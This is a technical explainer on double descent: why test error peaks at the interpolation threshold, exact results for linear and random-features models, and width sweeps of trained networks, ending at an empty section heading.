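# Does the double descent peak fade in very wide models?

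## What is double descent, and what would make its peak transient?

In machine learning, double descent is a pattern where a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak occurs near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. The pattern appears in both linear regression and neural networks. It surprised many people because, in the standard textbook picture, error only rises once a model passes a certain size.

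The peak could be transient, fading once a network is wide enough, or it could mark a lasting boundary between two regimes, with wider networks lying further past it. These two readings overlap more than they seem to, and we need to define some terms to see where they conflict.

### The curve

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters (or weights). Training adjusts them until the formula's outputs match the labels on n known examples. The training error is the average mistake on those n examples. The test error is the average mistake on fresh examples from the same source, and this is the number that matters to anyone who wants to use the model. Write p for the number of parameters and γ = p/n for the number of parameters per example. In a neural network the usual way to raise p is to raise the width, the number of units in each layer. (Parameter count is a convenient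 axis, but Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, caution that it may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models.)

A model with very few parameters underfits, so its training and test errors are both high. Adding parameters lowers both at first. Beyond a certain size, the model has enough freedom to fit accidents of the particular sample, so test error rises while training error keeps falling. When training error reaches zero, the model interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, including any that are wrong. The smallest size at which this happens is the interpolation threshold, and the local maximum of test error near it is the interpolation peak. Models beyond the threshold, which have more parameters than they need to interpolate, are called over-parameterised. They all have zero training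 error, but test error falls again as they get larger. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, reported that this second descent typically ends below the minimum test error of the first.

For a linear model with one output, the threshold is at p = n, because it generally takes n unknowns to satisfy n equations. With K classes, the threshold rises to about nK. In a small network that Belkin and colleagues trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

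The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, borrow a definition of effective model complexity from the experimental work of Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. It is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches, on average, a training error of about zero. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights can lower this number without changing the number of parameters.

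### Why the error peaks at the threshold

Label noise is random error in the training labels, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". It does the most damage at the threshold, and a model with one parameter and one training example shows why. If the model is y = wx, only w = y/x fits the example exactly. When x = 0.01 and the label is off by 0.1, the weight is off by 10, and so is the prediction at x = 1.

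A model with more parameters than examples has a choice of solutions. The equation w₁ + w₂ = 2, for example, holds for (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). Of all its solutions, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squared weights, which makes it the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a step in the direction that lowers the training error. Lafon and Thomas prove that in an over-parameterised linear model it converges to the minimum-norm solution, provided that the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. This is also why extra parameters reduce the effect of noise in the one-example case. The model can spread its fit over all its inputs, and a hundred inputs are very unlikely to all be close to zero.

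Statisticians describe the same thing by splitting the expected squared error into pieces:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²

Bias is the error of the average model, where the average runs over many possible training sets. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve has bias because it misses in the same places every time. Variance is the scatter of individual models around that average. A wiggly curve through every noisy point has variance because it misses in different places with each new sample. The blow-up in y = wx is also variance, because another draw of the noise would have put the weight 10 too low instead of 10 too high. The rest of the error is σ², the variance of the label noise, which no predictor can remove. The excess risk is the total error minus σ². A model that always predicts zero has no variance, so its excess risk, called the null risk, is all bias.

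Much of the argument about wide networks concerns how large the learned solution is, which can be measured by its parameter norm or its function norm. The parameter norm is the size of the weight vector. The function norm is the root mean square size of the model's outputs over inputs. Take a model with a single weight of 1, and replace its input by 100 copies of that input with a weight of 0.01 each. The outputs are identical, so the function norm hasn't changed, but the parameter norm has dropped from 1 to 0.1. A falling parameter norm in wide models can therefore come partly from spreading the same function over more weights. That doesn't always explain the whole drop. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues multiplied the norm by the square root of the number of features, which cancels the splitting effect, and it still fell from about 695 with 40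 features to about 159 with 4,000. The fitted curve also looked smoother. They attribute the second descent to larger models containing more interpolating solutions, including simpler ones.

### Where the idea came from

The name "double descent" dates from 2019, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when a group at the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression. The group kept the model's size fixed and found double descent when they plotted error against the number of training examples. *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989) connected the minimum-norm solution's overfitting with the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which reflects how unequally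 the inputs vary in different directions. Directions in which the inputs barely vary correspond to x = 0.01 in the example above.

Physicists took up the problem almost at once. Statistical physics deals with systems so large that random details average out and a few ratios determine their behaviour, and a model with very many weights and random examples is such a system. Loog and colleagues credit the first theoretical result to Manfred Opper and co-workers in 1990, who showed that, in particular settings and in the limit of infinitely many parameters, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio n/p moves away from 1.

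Later in the decade Bos and Opper, in *Dynamics of Training*, calculated the course of training for a linear network that learns from the outputs of a non-linear "teacher" network. The labels contained no noise, but a linear student can't copy a non-linear teacher perfectly, and the part it can't copy acts much like noise. In their calculation, this unlearnable part produced overfitting near n = p, and the time needed to train to completion diverged in the same region. With early stopping, training time rose only slightly there.

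In 2000, Robert Duin produced the first curves of this kind on real-world data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis. Some methods showed no peak. Loog and colleagues point out that the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap, improved steadily in Duin's experiments.

Belkin and colleagues were not the first to see a peak, but in 2019 they connected it to the textbook curve, named the combined curve double descent, and showed it in neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) as well as in linear methods. They also offered reasons why the peak had been overlooked for so long, including that it is narrow enough for a coarse sweep over model sizes to miss. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces double descent in a linear model with random features and argues that nothing about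 it is peculiar to deep learning. The work before 2019 supports his argument.

### Three meanings of "transient"

The Thomson-CSF group varied n, and Duin varied p. Loog and colleagues remark that what intuitively matters is the sample size relative to the model's complexity, so the choice of axis may not matter much for locating the peak, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the peak goes away.

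In a width sweep, the data stay fixed and the network gets wider. The peak is transient in this first sense if the error due to the threshold shrinks toward zero as p grows. The total test error can stay above zero, since a very wide model trained on too few examples can still be badly biased.

A stronger claim is that a very wide network never shows the peak, however its training data or schedule changes. The natural test is a data sweep, which varies n at fixed p, or a change in the length of training. At ten times its threshold width for 4,000 images, the digit classifier has about 500 hidden units and 400,000 parameters, which puts it far into the second descent. If the threshold stays at nK, increasing the training set to about 40,000 images brings the same network back to its threshold.

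The remaining possibility is that the peak is a small-sample artefact that appears in experiments with a few thousand examples and would flatten out if data and model grew together. To test this with joint scaling, researchers would raise n and p at a fixed ratio γ and check whether the peak gets lower.

One formula shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Let E₀ be the error that the best possible linear student would still make in Bos and Opper's model. Their solution implies that, for γ > 1 and training to completion, the part of the teacher that a linear student cannot copy adds a further error of E₀/(γ − 1). The numbers below follow from that expression, which is exact only for very large systems.

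| Situation | n | p | γ | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the threshold | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 10 E₀ |
| Same data, ten times as many parameters | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 | 0.1 E₀ |
| That larger network, ten times the data | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 | 10 E₀ |
| First row with data and model both a thousand times larger | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 | 10 E₀ |

Increasing width at fixed data cuts the added error a hundredfold, so the peak is transient in the first sense. Adding more data then restores all of that error, because a very wide network still reaches the peak once the dataset is large enough. Only an infinitely wide network would avoid it for every finite dataset. Growing width and data in proportion changes nothing, because the formula depends only on their ratio. A linear student with random inputs is very different from a trained deep network, where any of these three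 results might not hold. But the example does show that evidence of fading under one kind of scaling can't be applied to the others without further argument.

### What a phase transition is

A phase transition is an abrupt change in behaviour that gets sharper as the system gets larger. A cluster of a few dozen water molecules goes from liquid-like to solid-like over a range of temperatures, whereas a bucketful of water freezes at almost exactly one temperature. Because this sharpening with size distinguishes phase transitions, the relevant experiment for a learning system is joint scaling.

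Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, found a transition of this kind at n = p in a linear network that learns from a linear teacher. With fewer examples than weights, the error levels off at a fraction 1 − n/p of its starting value; with more, it falls to zero. Learning time diverges at the boundary in proportion to 1/(√(n/p) − 1)², so learning that takes one unit of time at n = 4p takes a hundred at n = 1.21p. Noise makes the boundary much more conspicuous. In their model the noise is random jitter in the weight updates rather than wrong labels, but it has the familiar effect of adding an error that grows without limit as n falls toward p.

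This is consistent with wide networks doing well. The transition at γ = 1 contributes little to the error of a network at γ = 11, but the network would still reach it if the dataset grew elevenfold. Similarly, water at room temperature still has a freezing point. "The peak fades with width" and "the threshold is a lasting phase transition" can therefore both be true, as they are in the linear case. They conflict only if fading means that a wide network can never return to the peak, or that the peak flattens out under joint scaling.

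The height of the peak is a poor guide to whether a model has a phase transition. *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression* (2024) analyses a regression method that ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. The training error has a phase transition at a critical load (the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions), and the test error shows double descent. The tolerance acts as a regulariser that suppresses and shifts the peaks, so a system may have a phase transition even when its test error curve has no visible peak.

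## What happens to the peak in models that can be solved exactly?

For a few simple models, mathematicians can calculate the whole test error curve instead of measuring it. In most of these models, the error due to the peak shrinks as the model widens past the threshold. But the total error can either settle at a low value or climb back to the error of a model that always predicts zero, depending on what the extra parameters add.

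### Linear regression on random inputs

The simplest case is minimum-norm linear regression, which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out in detail. ("Ridgeless" refers to a ridge penalty, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, that shrinks to zero.) In their basic version, each example has p independent random inputs with mean zero and variance one, so the data vary equally in every direction. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The true weights have squared length r², which measures the strength of the signal and also equals the null risk. As n and p grow at a fixed ratio γ = p/n, the excess risk approaches

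σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Below the threshold, all of this is variance. Above it, the r² term is bias and the σ² term is variance.

The bias comes from directions that the data don't cover. When p > n, the n examples span only an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional input space, and the minimum-norm solution has no component outside it. Because the examples point in random directions, this subspace captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weight vector, and the model misses the remaining 1 − n/p.

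The variance depends on the singular values of the data matrix, which has one row per example and one column per input. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Fitting the labels reverses this scaling, so it divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value. The resulting variance is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over all non-zero singular values s, so a single value of 0.1 adds 100σ².

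In a large random matrix of this kind, the smallest non-zero singular value is roughly the difference between √p and √n. With n = 1,000 examples, it is about 32 at p = 4,000, 13 at p = 2,000 and 1.5 at p = 1,100. At p = 1,000 it drops to a few hundredths, and the reciprocal of its square dominates the sum.

A proof by Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, helps to explain why the matrix gets so close to singular at p = n. Subtracting from one example everything that the other n − 1 examples already cover leaves a remainder in p − n + 1 dimensions. The model has to use this remainder to fit whatever is peculiar to that example's label, including noise. With 100 examples and 200 inputs, the remainder has a squared length of about 101, so small weights are enough. With 100 inputs, it is a single random number, which is often close to zero. The model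 then needs large weights, as in the earlier one-parameter model y = wx with x = 0.01, and this can happen with any of the 100 examples.

For Gaussian inputs, the average of 1/(squared length of the remainder) is exactly 1/(p − n − 1), except at p = n and p = n + 1, where it is infinite. Summing over the n examples gives a variance of σ²n/(p − n − 1), which approaches σ²/(γ − 1) in large systems. Below the threshold, the same argument applied to the columns of the matrix gives σ²p/(n − p − 1).

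So the peak needs both small singular values and something for them to amplify. In the linear model with σ² = 0, there is no peak at p = n, even though the matrix is just as close to singular there. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found the same two conditions in real data. They reconstructed sea surface temperatures at 44,219 ocean locations from up to 200 sensors, using 100 spatial patterns learned from past records. Across 16 combinations of design choices, the unregularised error spiked near 100 sensors, and sometimes earlier, if the readings contained sensor noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns. When the readings contained neither, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the map perfectly. Their matrices came from ocean data and often from deliberately chosen sensor sites, so the mechanism doesn't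 depend on the idealised randomness assumed in the theory.

### A fading peak and a useless model

Here is the linear model's excess risk with r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 1.46 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.11 | 9.11 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 9.91 |

The variance falls as the transient reading predicts, and at γ = 100 it is a thousandth of its value at γ = 1.1. But the total risk falls only until γ ≈ 1.46, then climbs towards the null risk of 10. At γ = 100 the model's predictions have almost no noise because they are all close to zero.

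Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum past the threshold is at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². This minimum exists only when SNR is above 1. With r² = σ² = 1, the excess risk past the threshold is 1 + 1/(γ(γ − 1)), which falls as γ grows, from 1.5 at γ = 2 to about 1.01 at γ = 10. A plot would show a second descent, but at every γ > 1 the risk is still above the null risk of 1, which is the risk of a model that ignores the data.

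The table varies the task as well as the model's width, because p is both the number of parameters in the model and the number of unknown weights in the task. With 100 examples, going from γ = 2 to γ = 10 raises the number of unknown weights from 200 to 1,000, while the total signal stays at 10. The examples still give information about only 100 directions, and each direction now holds a fifth as much of the signal. The climb back to the null risk is therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone trains a wider network on the same dataset.

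### Adding features to a fixed task

Belkin, Hsu and Xu keep the task fixed. The label depends on D inputs, and the model uses a random selection of p of them. The omitted inputs still affect the labels, so they act as extra noise for the model. Increasing p adds parameters and also reduces this noise.

For p ≥ n + 2, their result for the excess risk can be rearranged into

r²(1 − n/D) + [σ² + r²(1 − p/D)] × n/(p − n − 1)

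The first term doesn't contain p, because adding inputs to the model reduces the signal lost by leaving inputs out and increases the signal lost for lack of examples by exactly the same amount. Only the second term, the amplified noise, changes with width. It falls as the model gets wider because there is less noise to amplify and the amplification is weaker.

They plot the case D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Their formulas give an excess risk of 1 for the empty model, about 1.7 with 20 inputs and about 26 with 38. Past the peak, the excess risk falls to 3.0 with 50 inputs, 1.5 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100. It is lowest at p = D, and they prove that this happens whenever r²/σ² is above D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here.

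The earlier linear formula also gives the endpoint of 0.63 for this signal and noise at γ = 2.5, because at p = D the model uses every input and the two set-ups are the same. In the earlier sweep, though, the error reaches a minimum of 0.36 at γ = 1.25 and is rising at γ = 2.5. So the same model, with the same error, can seem to have too many parameters or to benefit from having many, depending on which smaller models it is compared with.

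The second descent doesn't always reach a lower risk than the first on a fixed task either. Suppose the square of the j-th input's true weight is proportional to 1/j², and the modeller knows this order and adds the strongest inputs first. Belkin and colleagues call such a selection "prescient". For the same n, D and noise, their formula then gives a minimum excess risk of about 0.08 at 14 inputs, compared with 0.63 for all 100. Very wide models do best in this setting when useful features are plentiful, individually weak and hard to tell apart. Belkin and colleagues point out that this is common in machine learning, while scientists often choose their variables carefully.

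These sweeps end at p = D, when the inputs run out, but Hastie and colleagues also consider models with unlimited inputs. In one version, new inputs are independent of the old ones and carry less and less of the signal. The best model can then lie past the threshold, but the risk eventually rises again as more inputs are added. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and an unexplained share of signal that shrinks as 1/(1 + γ), the excess risk reaches a minimum of about 4.6 between γ = 5 and γ = 6, then slowly returns to the null risk of 5. It rises because the minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over more and more inputs that are nearly useless.

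In another version, the labels depend on a small number of hidden quantities, 20 in the plots, and each input is a noisy reading of those quantities. Each extra input therefore helps average out the noise. Beyond the threshold, the error keeps falling as γ grows and is lowest in the limit of infinite γ. This latent space model is closer to a neural network, where additional hidden units are further functions of the same data rather than new measurements of something unrelated.

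The peak also appears in models built from waves instead of Gaussian inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu had analysed a model that reconstructs a signal from a random subset of sample points, using a random subset of frequencies, but only without noise and past the threshold. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) extends the analysis to noisy data and to models below the threshold. If there is no noise and the model sees 90% of the points, the paper's formula for large systems gives a full double descent. The error falls from 1 with no frequencies to 0.6 with 60% of them, rises to infinity at 90%, and falls to 0.1 with all of them. If the noise has at least as much total energy as the signal, no model past the threshold beats predicting zero, although the error there still falls with every added frequency.

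### Random features

In a random features model, width can change without changing the task or the data. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Each hidden unit takes a random weighted sum of the d inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the number of parameters p is the number of hidden units. The model is also a stand-in for real networks whose weights barely move during training, a regime known as lazy training. The output of such a network is nearly linear in the changes to its weights, and its starting weights determine a fixed set of random features.

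Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error in the limit where p, n and d all become large at fixed ratios. They proved that the ridgeless error diverges at p = n, falls strictly beyond it and approaches a finite value at large width. (They take the penalty to zero after the system size goes to infinity. They conjecture, but don't prove, that exact interpolation gives the same answer.)

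Their general formula is long, but it becomes short in specific cases. Take a linear target, three examples per input dimension, and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. For γ > 1 it then reduces to approximately

r²[0.0278 + 0.145/(γ − 1)] + σ²[0.322 + 1/(γ − 1)]

The peak comes from the two terms with γ − 1 in the denominator, and both vanish at infinite width. The comparison below again uses r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

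| γ | Linear regression, task grows with p | Random features, fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 9.91 | 0.62 |
| Infinite | 10 | 0.60 |

The random features model has a higher peak than the other model, but its excess risk in the limit of infinite width is much lower. That limit is 0.60, not far above the 0.5 that ordinary regression on the raw inputs reaches with three examples per input variable. The gains shrink steadily as the model widens, and most of the improvement has occurred by ten times the threshold width.

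Setting σ² = 0 removes the peak from linear regression but not from this model, because the term 0.145r²/(γ − 1) remains. Mei and Montanari consider this important because many machine learning tasks have almost no label noise. The peak remains partly because, as in Bos and Opper's model, whatever the student can't copy acts much like noise. A finite set of random non-linear units can't reproduce even a linear target perfectly. In the regime Mei and Montanari study, the model also learns none of a target's non-linear part, which therefore behaves like label noise. They checked this in simulations with 300 examples and 100 input dimensions, and found nearly the same error curve for a task with label noise of variance 0.5 and two noise-free tasks with a non-linear part of the same size.

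That result also limits what "infinite width" means here. The width is much larger than the number of inputs, but the model learns nothing non-linear, however large that ratio is. Any non-linear part of the target remains in the error in full, and it also acts as noise.

### Which sources of randomness make the peak

A random features model depends on three random draws: the training inputs, the noise in their labels, and the first-layer weights. Mei and Montanari averaged over the label noise alone, so their "bias" includes the effects of the other two draws and diverges at the threshold.

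d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separated the pieces. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't mathematically rigorous, and checked the answers against simulations with 200 input dimensions. In their calculation, the variance due to label noise and the variance due to the random first layer both diverge at p = n. The variance due to the choice of training inputs stays finite, as does the bias once it no longer includes anything else. These two show only a kink at the threshold and remain constant beyond it if there is no ridge penalty.

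The flat pieces don't change with width, so the ReLU formula above gives the split, again for r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Source of error | γ = 1.1 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| Random first layer | 14.5 | 0 |
| Label noise | 10.3 | 0.32 |
| Choice of training inputs, and bias | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The first-layer variance shrinks toward zero in inverse proportion to the width. As the number of units grows, their combined effect approaches a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between pairs of inputs. In this kernel limit, the particular random draw no longer matters. Label noise still matters because an infinitely wide model fits the noisy labels too. So in the random features model the peak fades completely, but some of the harm from fitting noise remains however wide the model is.

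The split depends on the order in which one averages over the random draws, a weakness that Adlam and Pennington (2020) set out to fix in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The diverging part appears to come from the first-layer weights under one order and from the training data under the reverse order, though both are legitimate calculations of the same quantity.

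Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice by giving interactions their own terms. For example, let a and b be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the output be a × b. The output averages to zero over either coin, whatever the value of the other. Neither coin alone explains any of the variance, so all of it comes from their interaction. Adlam and Pennington prove that only one way of splitting the variance treats all sources alike and stays consistent when some of them are averaged out.

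Under this split, the interaction between the first-layer weights and the training inputs diverges at the threshold, and so does the interaction of both with the label noise. The weights alone and the inputs alone contribute only finite amounts. Label noise makes the peak higher but isn't necessary for it. The peak comes from a bad match between the random units and the dataset, when some combination of the units barely responds to any of the training inputs and the fit has to give it an enormous weight.

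Averaging the predictions of networks with different first layers (an ensemble) or of networks trained on different samples of data (bagging) should therefore remove the peak. D'Ascoli and colleagues calculated that, past the threshold, averaging K networks with different first layers, all trained on the same data, divides the diverging terms by K. The term 1/(γ − 1) in the ReLU formula becomes 1/(K(γ − 1)), so an ensemble of ten networks at γ = 1.1 has the same excess risk as one network at γ = 2, about 3.05. At any width past the threshold, an infinite ensemble has the same error as an infinitely wide network.

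In this model, width removes the peak by averaging over random units, so widening a network past the threshold has the same benefit as using a large ensemble. Below the threshold, widening and ensembling differ, because doubling the width of a network at γ = 0.5 puts it at the peak, while averaging two such networks doesn't.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also tried the comparison on five-layer networks that sorted CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into two groups. When they forced the weights to stay close to their starting values, the error of a 20-network ensemble was roughly flat past the threshold, as the theory predicts. When they let the weights move further, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The random features account holds for lazy networks and starts to fail once the hidden units learn.

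### Training the hidden weights instead

In *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020) compared using gradient descent to train only the output weights of a two-layer network with using it to train only the hidden weights. Training the output weights gives a random features model, and they found the usual sharp peak in its risk when the number of hidden units h is close to n. They found that the risk doesn't depend on h when only the hidden weights are trained.

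The contrast is easiest to see in a linear network, whose units simply pass on their weighted sums. Suppose there are twice as many inputs as examples, with r² = 10 and σ² = 1 as before. Their formulas give these excess risks:

| Hidden units | Training the output weights | Training the hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1n | 66 | 6 |
| 2n | 12 | 6 |
| 10n | 6.67 | 6 |
| 100n | 6.06 | 6 |

The long second descent in the middle column leads to the error that the right-hand network has at every width. If the hidden weights start at zero, gradient descent moves every unit's weights in the same direction, in proportion to the unit's fixed output weight. The units end up as scaled copies of one another, so the network computes a single weighted sum of the inputs. This sum converges to the minimum-norm solution on those inputs, so the risk is 6 for any number of hidden units, as in the linear regression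 table at γ = 2.

Ba and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for a class of smooth non-linear units if the hidden weights start very close to zero, the inputs are Gaussian and the target is linear. If the hidden weights start much larger, these weights barely move relative to their initial size and the network behaves like a kernel method. The risk again does not depend on width. Ba and colleagues conclude that the models in which double descent has been proven may not describe two-layer networks whose hidden weights are trained.

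That conclusion needs care, because their sweep may never pass near an interpolation threshold. With 2,000 inputs, 100 hidden units already have 200,000 trainable weights, compared with only 1,000 training examples. If the threshold were where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, even a network with one hidden unit would be past it. A flat curve over these widths therefore doesn't rule out a peak in networks small enough to have trouble fitting their training data.

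The peak also remains in the small-initialisation case. The risk there depends on the ratio of inputs to examples, and it diverges when the two are equal. A network with 2,000 inputs therefore peaks at 2,000 examples, and making the network wider does not move the peak. With more examples than that, the solution is ordinary least squares on the inputs, which does not fit noisy labels exactly even though the network has far more weights than examples.

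## What happens to the peak in trained neural networks?

Nobody has derived the full test error curve of a deep network in which every layer learns. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, calls a complete theory of double descent in such networks elusive. The evidence comes from training networks of different widths and measuring the test error of each. In these width sweeps, the peak appears near the interpolation threshold, label noise makes it taller, and the error falls as width increases further. But experiments that vary the amount of data or the length of training give less support to the idea that a wide network is permanently past the peak.

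### The width sweeps of 2019

The small digit classifier with a threshold at about 40,000 parameters comes from a width sweep by Belkin and colleagues. It was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a network with one hidden layer of H units and ten outputs has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters. Belkin and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and trained for up to 6,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

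Belkin and colleagues changed the training procedure at the threshold, where the peak appears, which is a weakness of their design. Small networks often get stuck before they reach their lowest possible training error. To avoid this, they started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. Above the threshold, they started from random weights. They also reduced the step size during training below the threshold and kept it fixed above.

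Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reran the experiment and found that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly where the initialisation changes. They conclude that the descent may well be an artefact. Two other results suggest that double descent doesn't depend on this change in initialisation. Belkin and colleagues ran the MNIST sweep with random starting weights at every width, and the double descent was still clear, although the results varied much more between runs. Allerbo and Schön used the same random initialisation at every width on CIFAR photographs and also found double descent in the number of hidden units. It disappeared when they replaced the number of units with their own complexity measure, which rates the widest networks as less complex. Double descent seems real, but the exact shape of the original MNIST curve deserves little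 weight.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) ran much larger sweeps on three kinds of network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image. ResNets are deeper convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate sentences. For the image networks, the width k is the number of filters in the first layer, and later layers have 2k, 4k and 8k filters. The standard version of their ResNet has k = 64.

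They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs and most of the CNNs for 500,000 steps, usually without any penalty on large weights. In some runs, they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels.

| Task | Network | Label noise | Peak over width | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | None | Plateau | No |
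| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Transformer | None added | Yes | No |

(The CNNs in the first two rows trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, a technique called data augmentation.)

Label noise clearly matters, but a peak over width can appear without it. Both image architectures showed a peak with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the task and what the network can represent, and that adding noise is simply a way to make a task harder. This fits the solvable models, where any part of the target that the student can't copy acts much like noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same experiments,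 adds that the peak without label noise is smaller and easy to miss.

The location of the peak is more informative than its height because it shows that the peak follows the interpolation threshold rather than a particular width. More label noise, data augmentation and additional training images all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks.

### How the error falls past the peak

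Geiger, Jacot and colleagues ran the most quantitative of these early sweeps in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019). They trained networks with five equally wide hidden layers to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The training set had 10,000 MNIST images, each compressed to ten numbers, and the test set had 50,000. At each network size, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

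The average test error had a sharp local maximum at the threshold, then declined slowly. For large networks, they fitted the decline with

test error = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4)

where N is the number of parameters, written p elsewhere. The formula gives an error of about 6.6% for 100,000 parameters, 5.9% for a million and 5.6% for ten million. These sizes correspond to roughly 160, 500 and 1,600 units per layer. At infinite width the error would be 5.4%, so what fades is the extra error on top of this plateau.

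Geiger and colleagues also explain where the exponent −1/2 comes from. In a very wide network, a training step on one image changes the output for another image by an amount that depends on a kernel, which measures how similarly the two outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The kernel averages contributions from all the hidden units. These contributions are random because the starting weights are random, so an average over h units typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√h. A network with five hidden layers of h units has N ≈ 4h² parameters, so 1/√h shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4). Because the kernel governs training, these fluctuations carry over to the trained network, and the outputs of two networks with different starting weights differ by an amount of order N^(−1/4).

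In regression, fluctuations in the network's output increase the squared test error by their mean square. In classification, a fluctuation slightly shifts the decision boundary, the surface where the output changes sign, so some test images flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Shifts in opposite directions are about equally likely, so effects proportional to the shift roughly cancel on average, and the remaining effect grows with the square of the shift. The fluctuation scales as N^(−1/4), so its square scales as N^(−1/2), which is proportional to 1/h. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the extra error. The variance due to the first layer falls at the same rate in the random features model.

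This is a scaling argument rather than a proof, and the data support it only approximately. The second term of the fitted formula is still large at realistic sizes. For example, going from 100,000 parameters to a million reduces the extra error by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3.2 for a pure N^(−1/2) law. Geiger and colleagues also measured how much error the fluctuations add, without assuming a plateau, and the best-fit exponent was −0.42 instead of −0.5. The argument also fails near the threshold, where the size of the network's output appears to diverge.

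A more direct test is to average the outputs of networks with different starting weights, which cancels their fluctuations without changing the width. If the fluctuations cause the slow decline, averaging should remove it. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the 20 networks at each size, the test error became almost flat past the threshold. In a separate check at a fixed size, they averaged m networks and found that the remaining extra error fell in proportion to 1/m. This supports the square law, because such averaging shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of √m.

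Geiger and colleagues repeated the sweep with CNNs on the full 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The threshold was just under 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters classified about 67% to 72% of the test images correctly, and the best wide network reached about 77.5%. The average of 20 networks with 64 filters reached 80.7%, better than any single network in the sweep. In the random features model, an average of narrow networks can at best match an infinitely wide one, so part of what changes with width in a trained CNN must be something other than the fading of random fluctuations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that narrower networks benefit from adapting their kernel to the data during training.

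### What newer sweeps add

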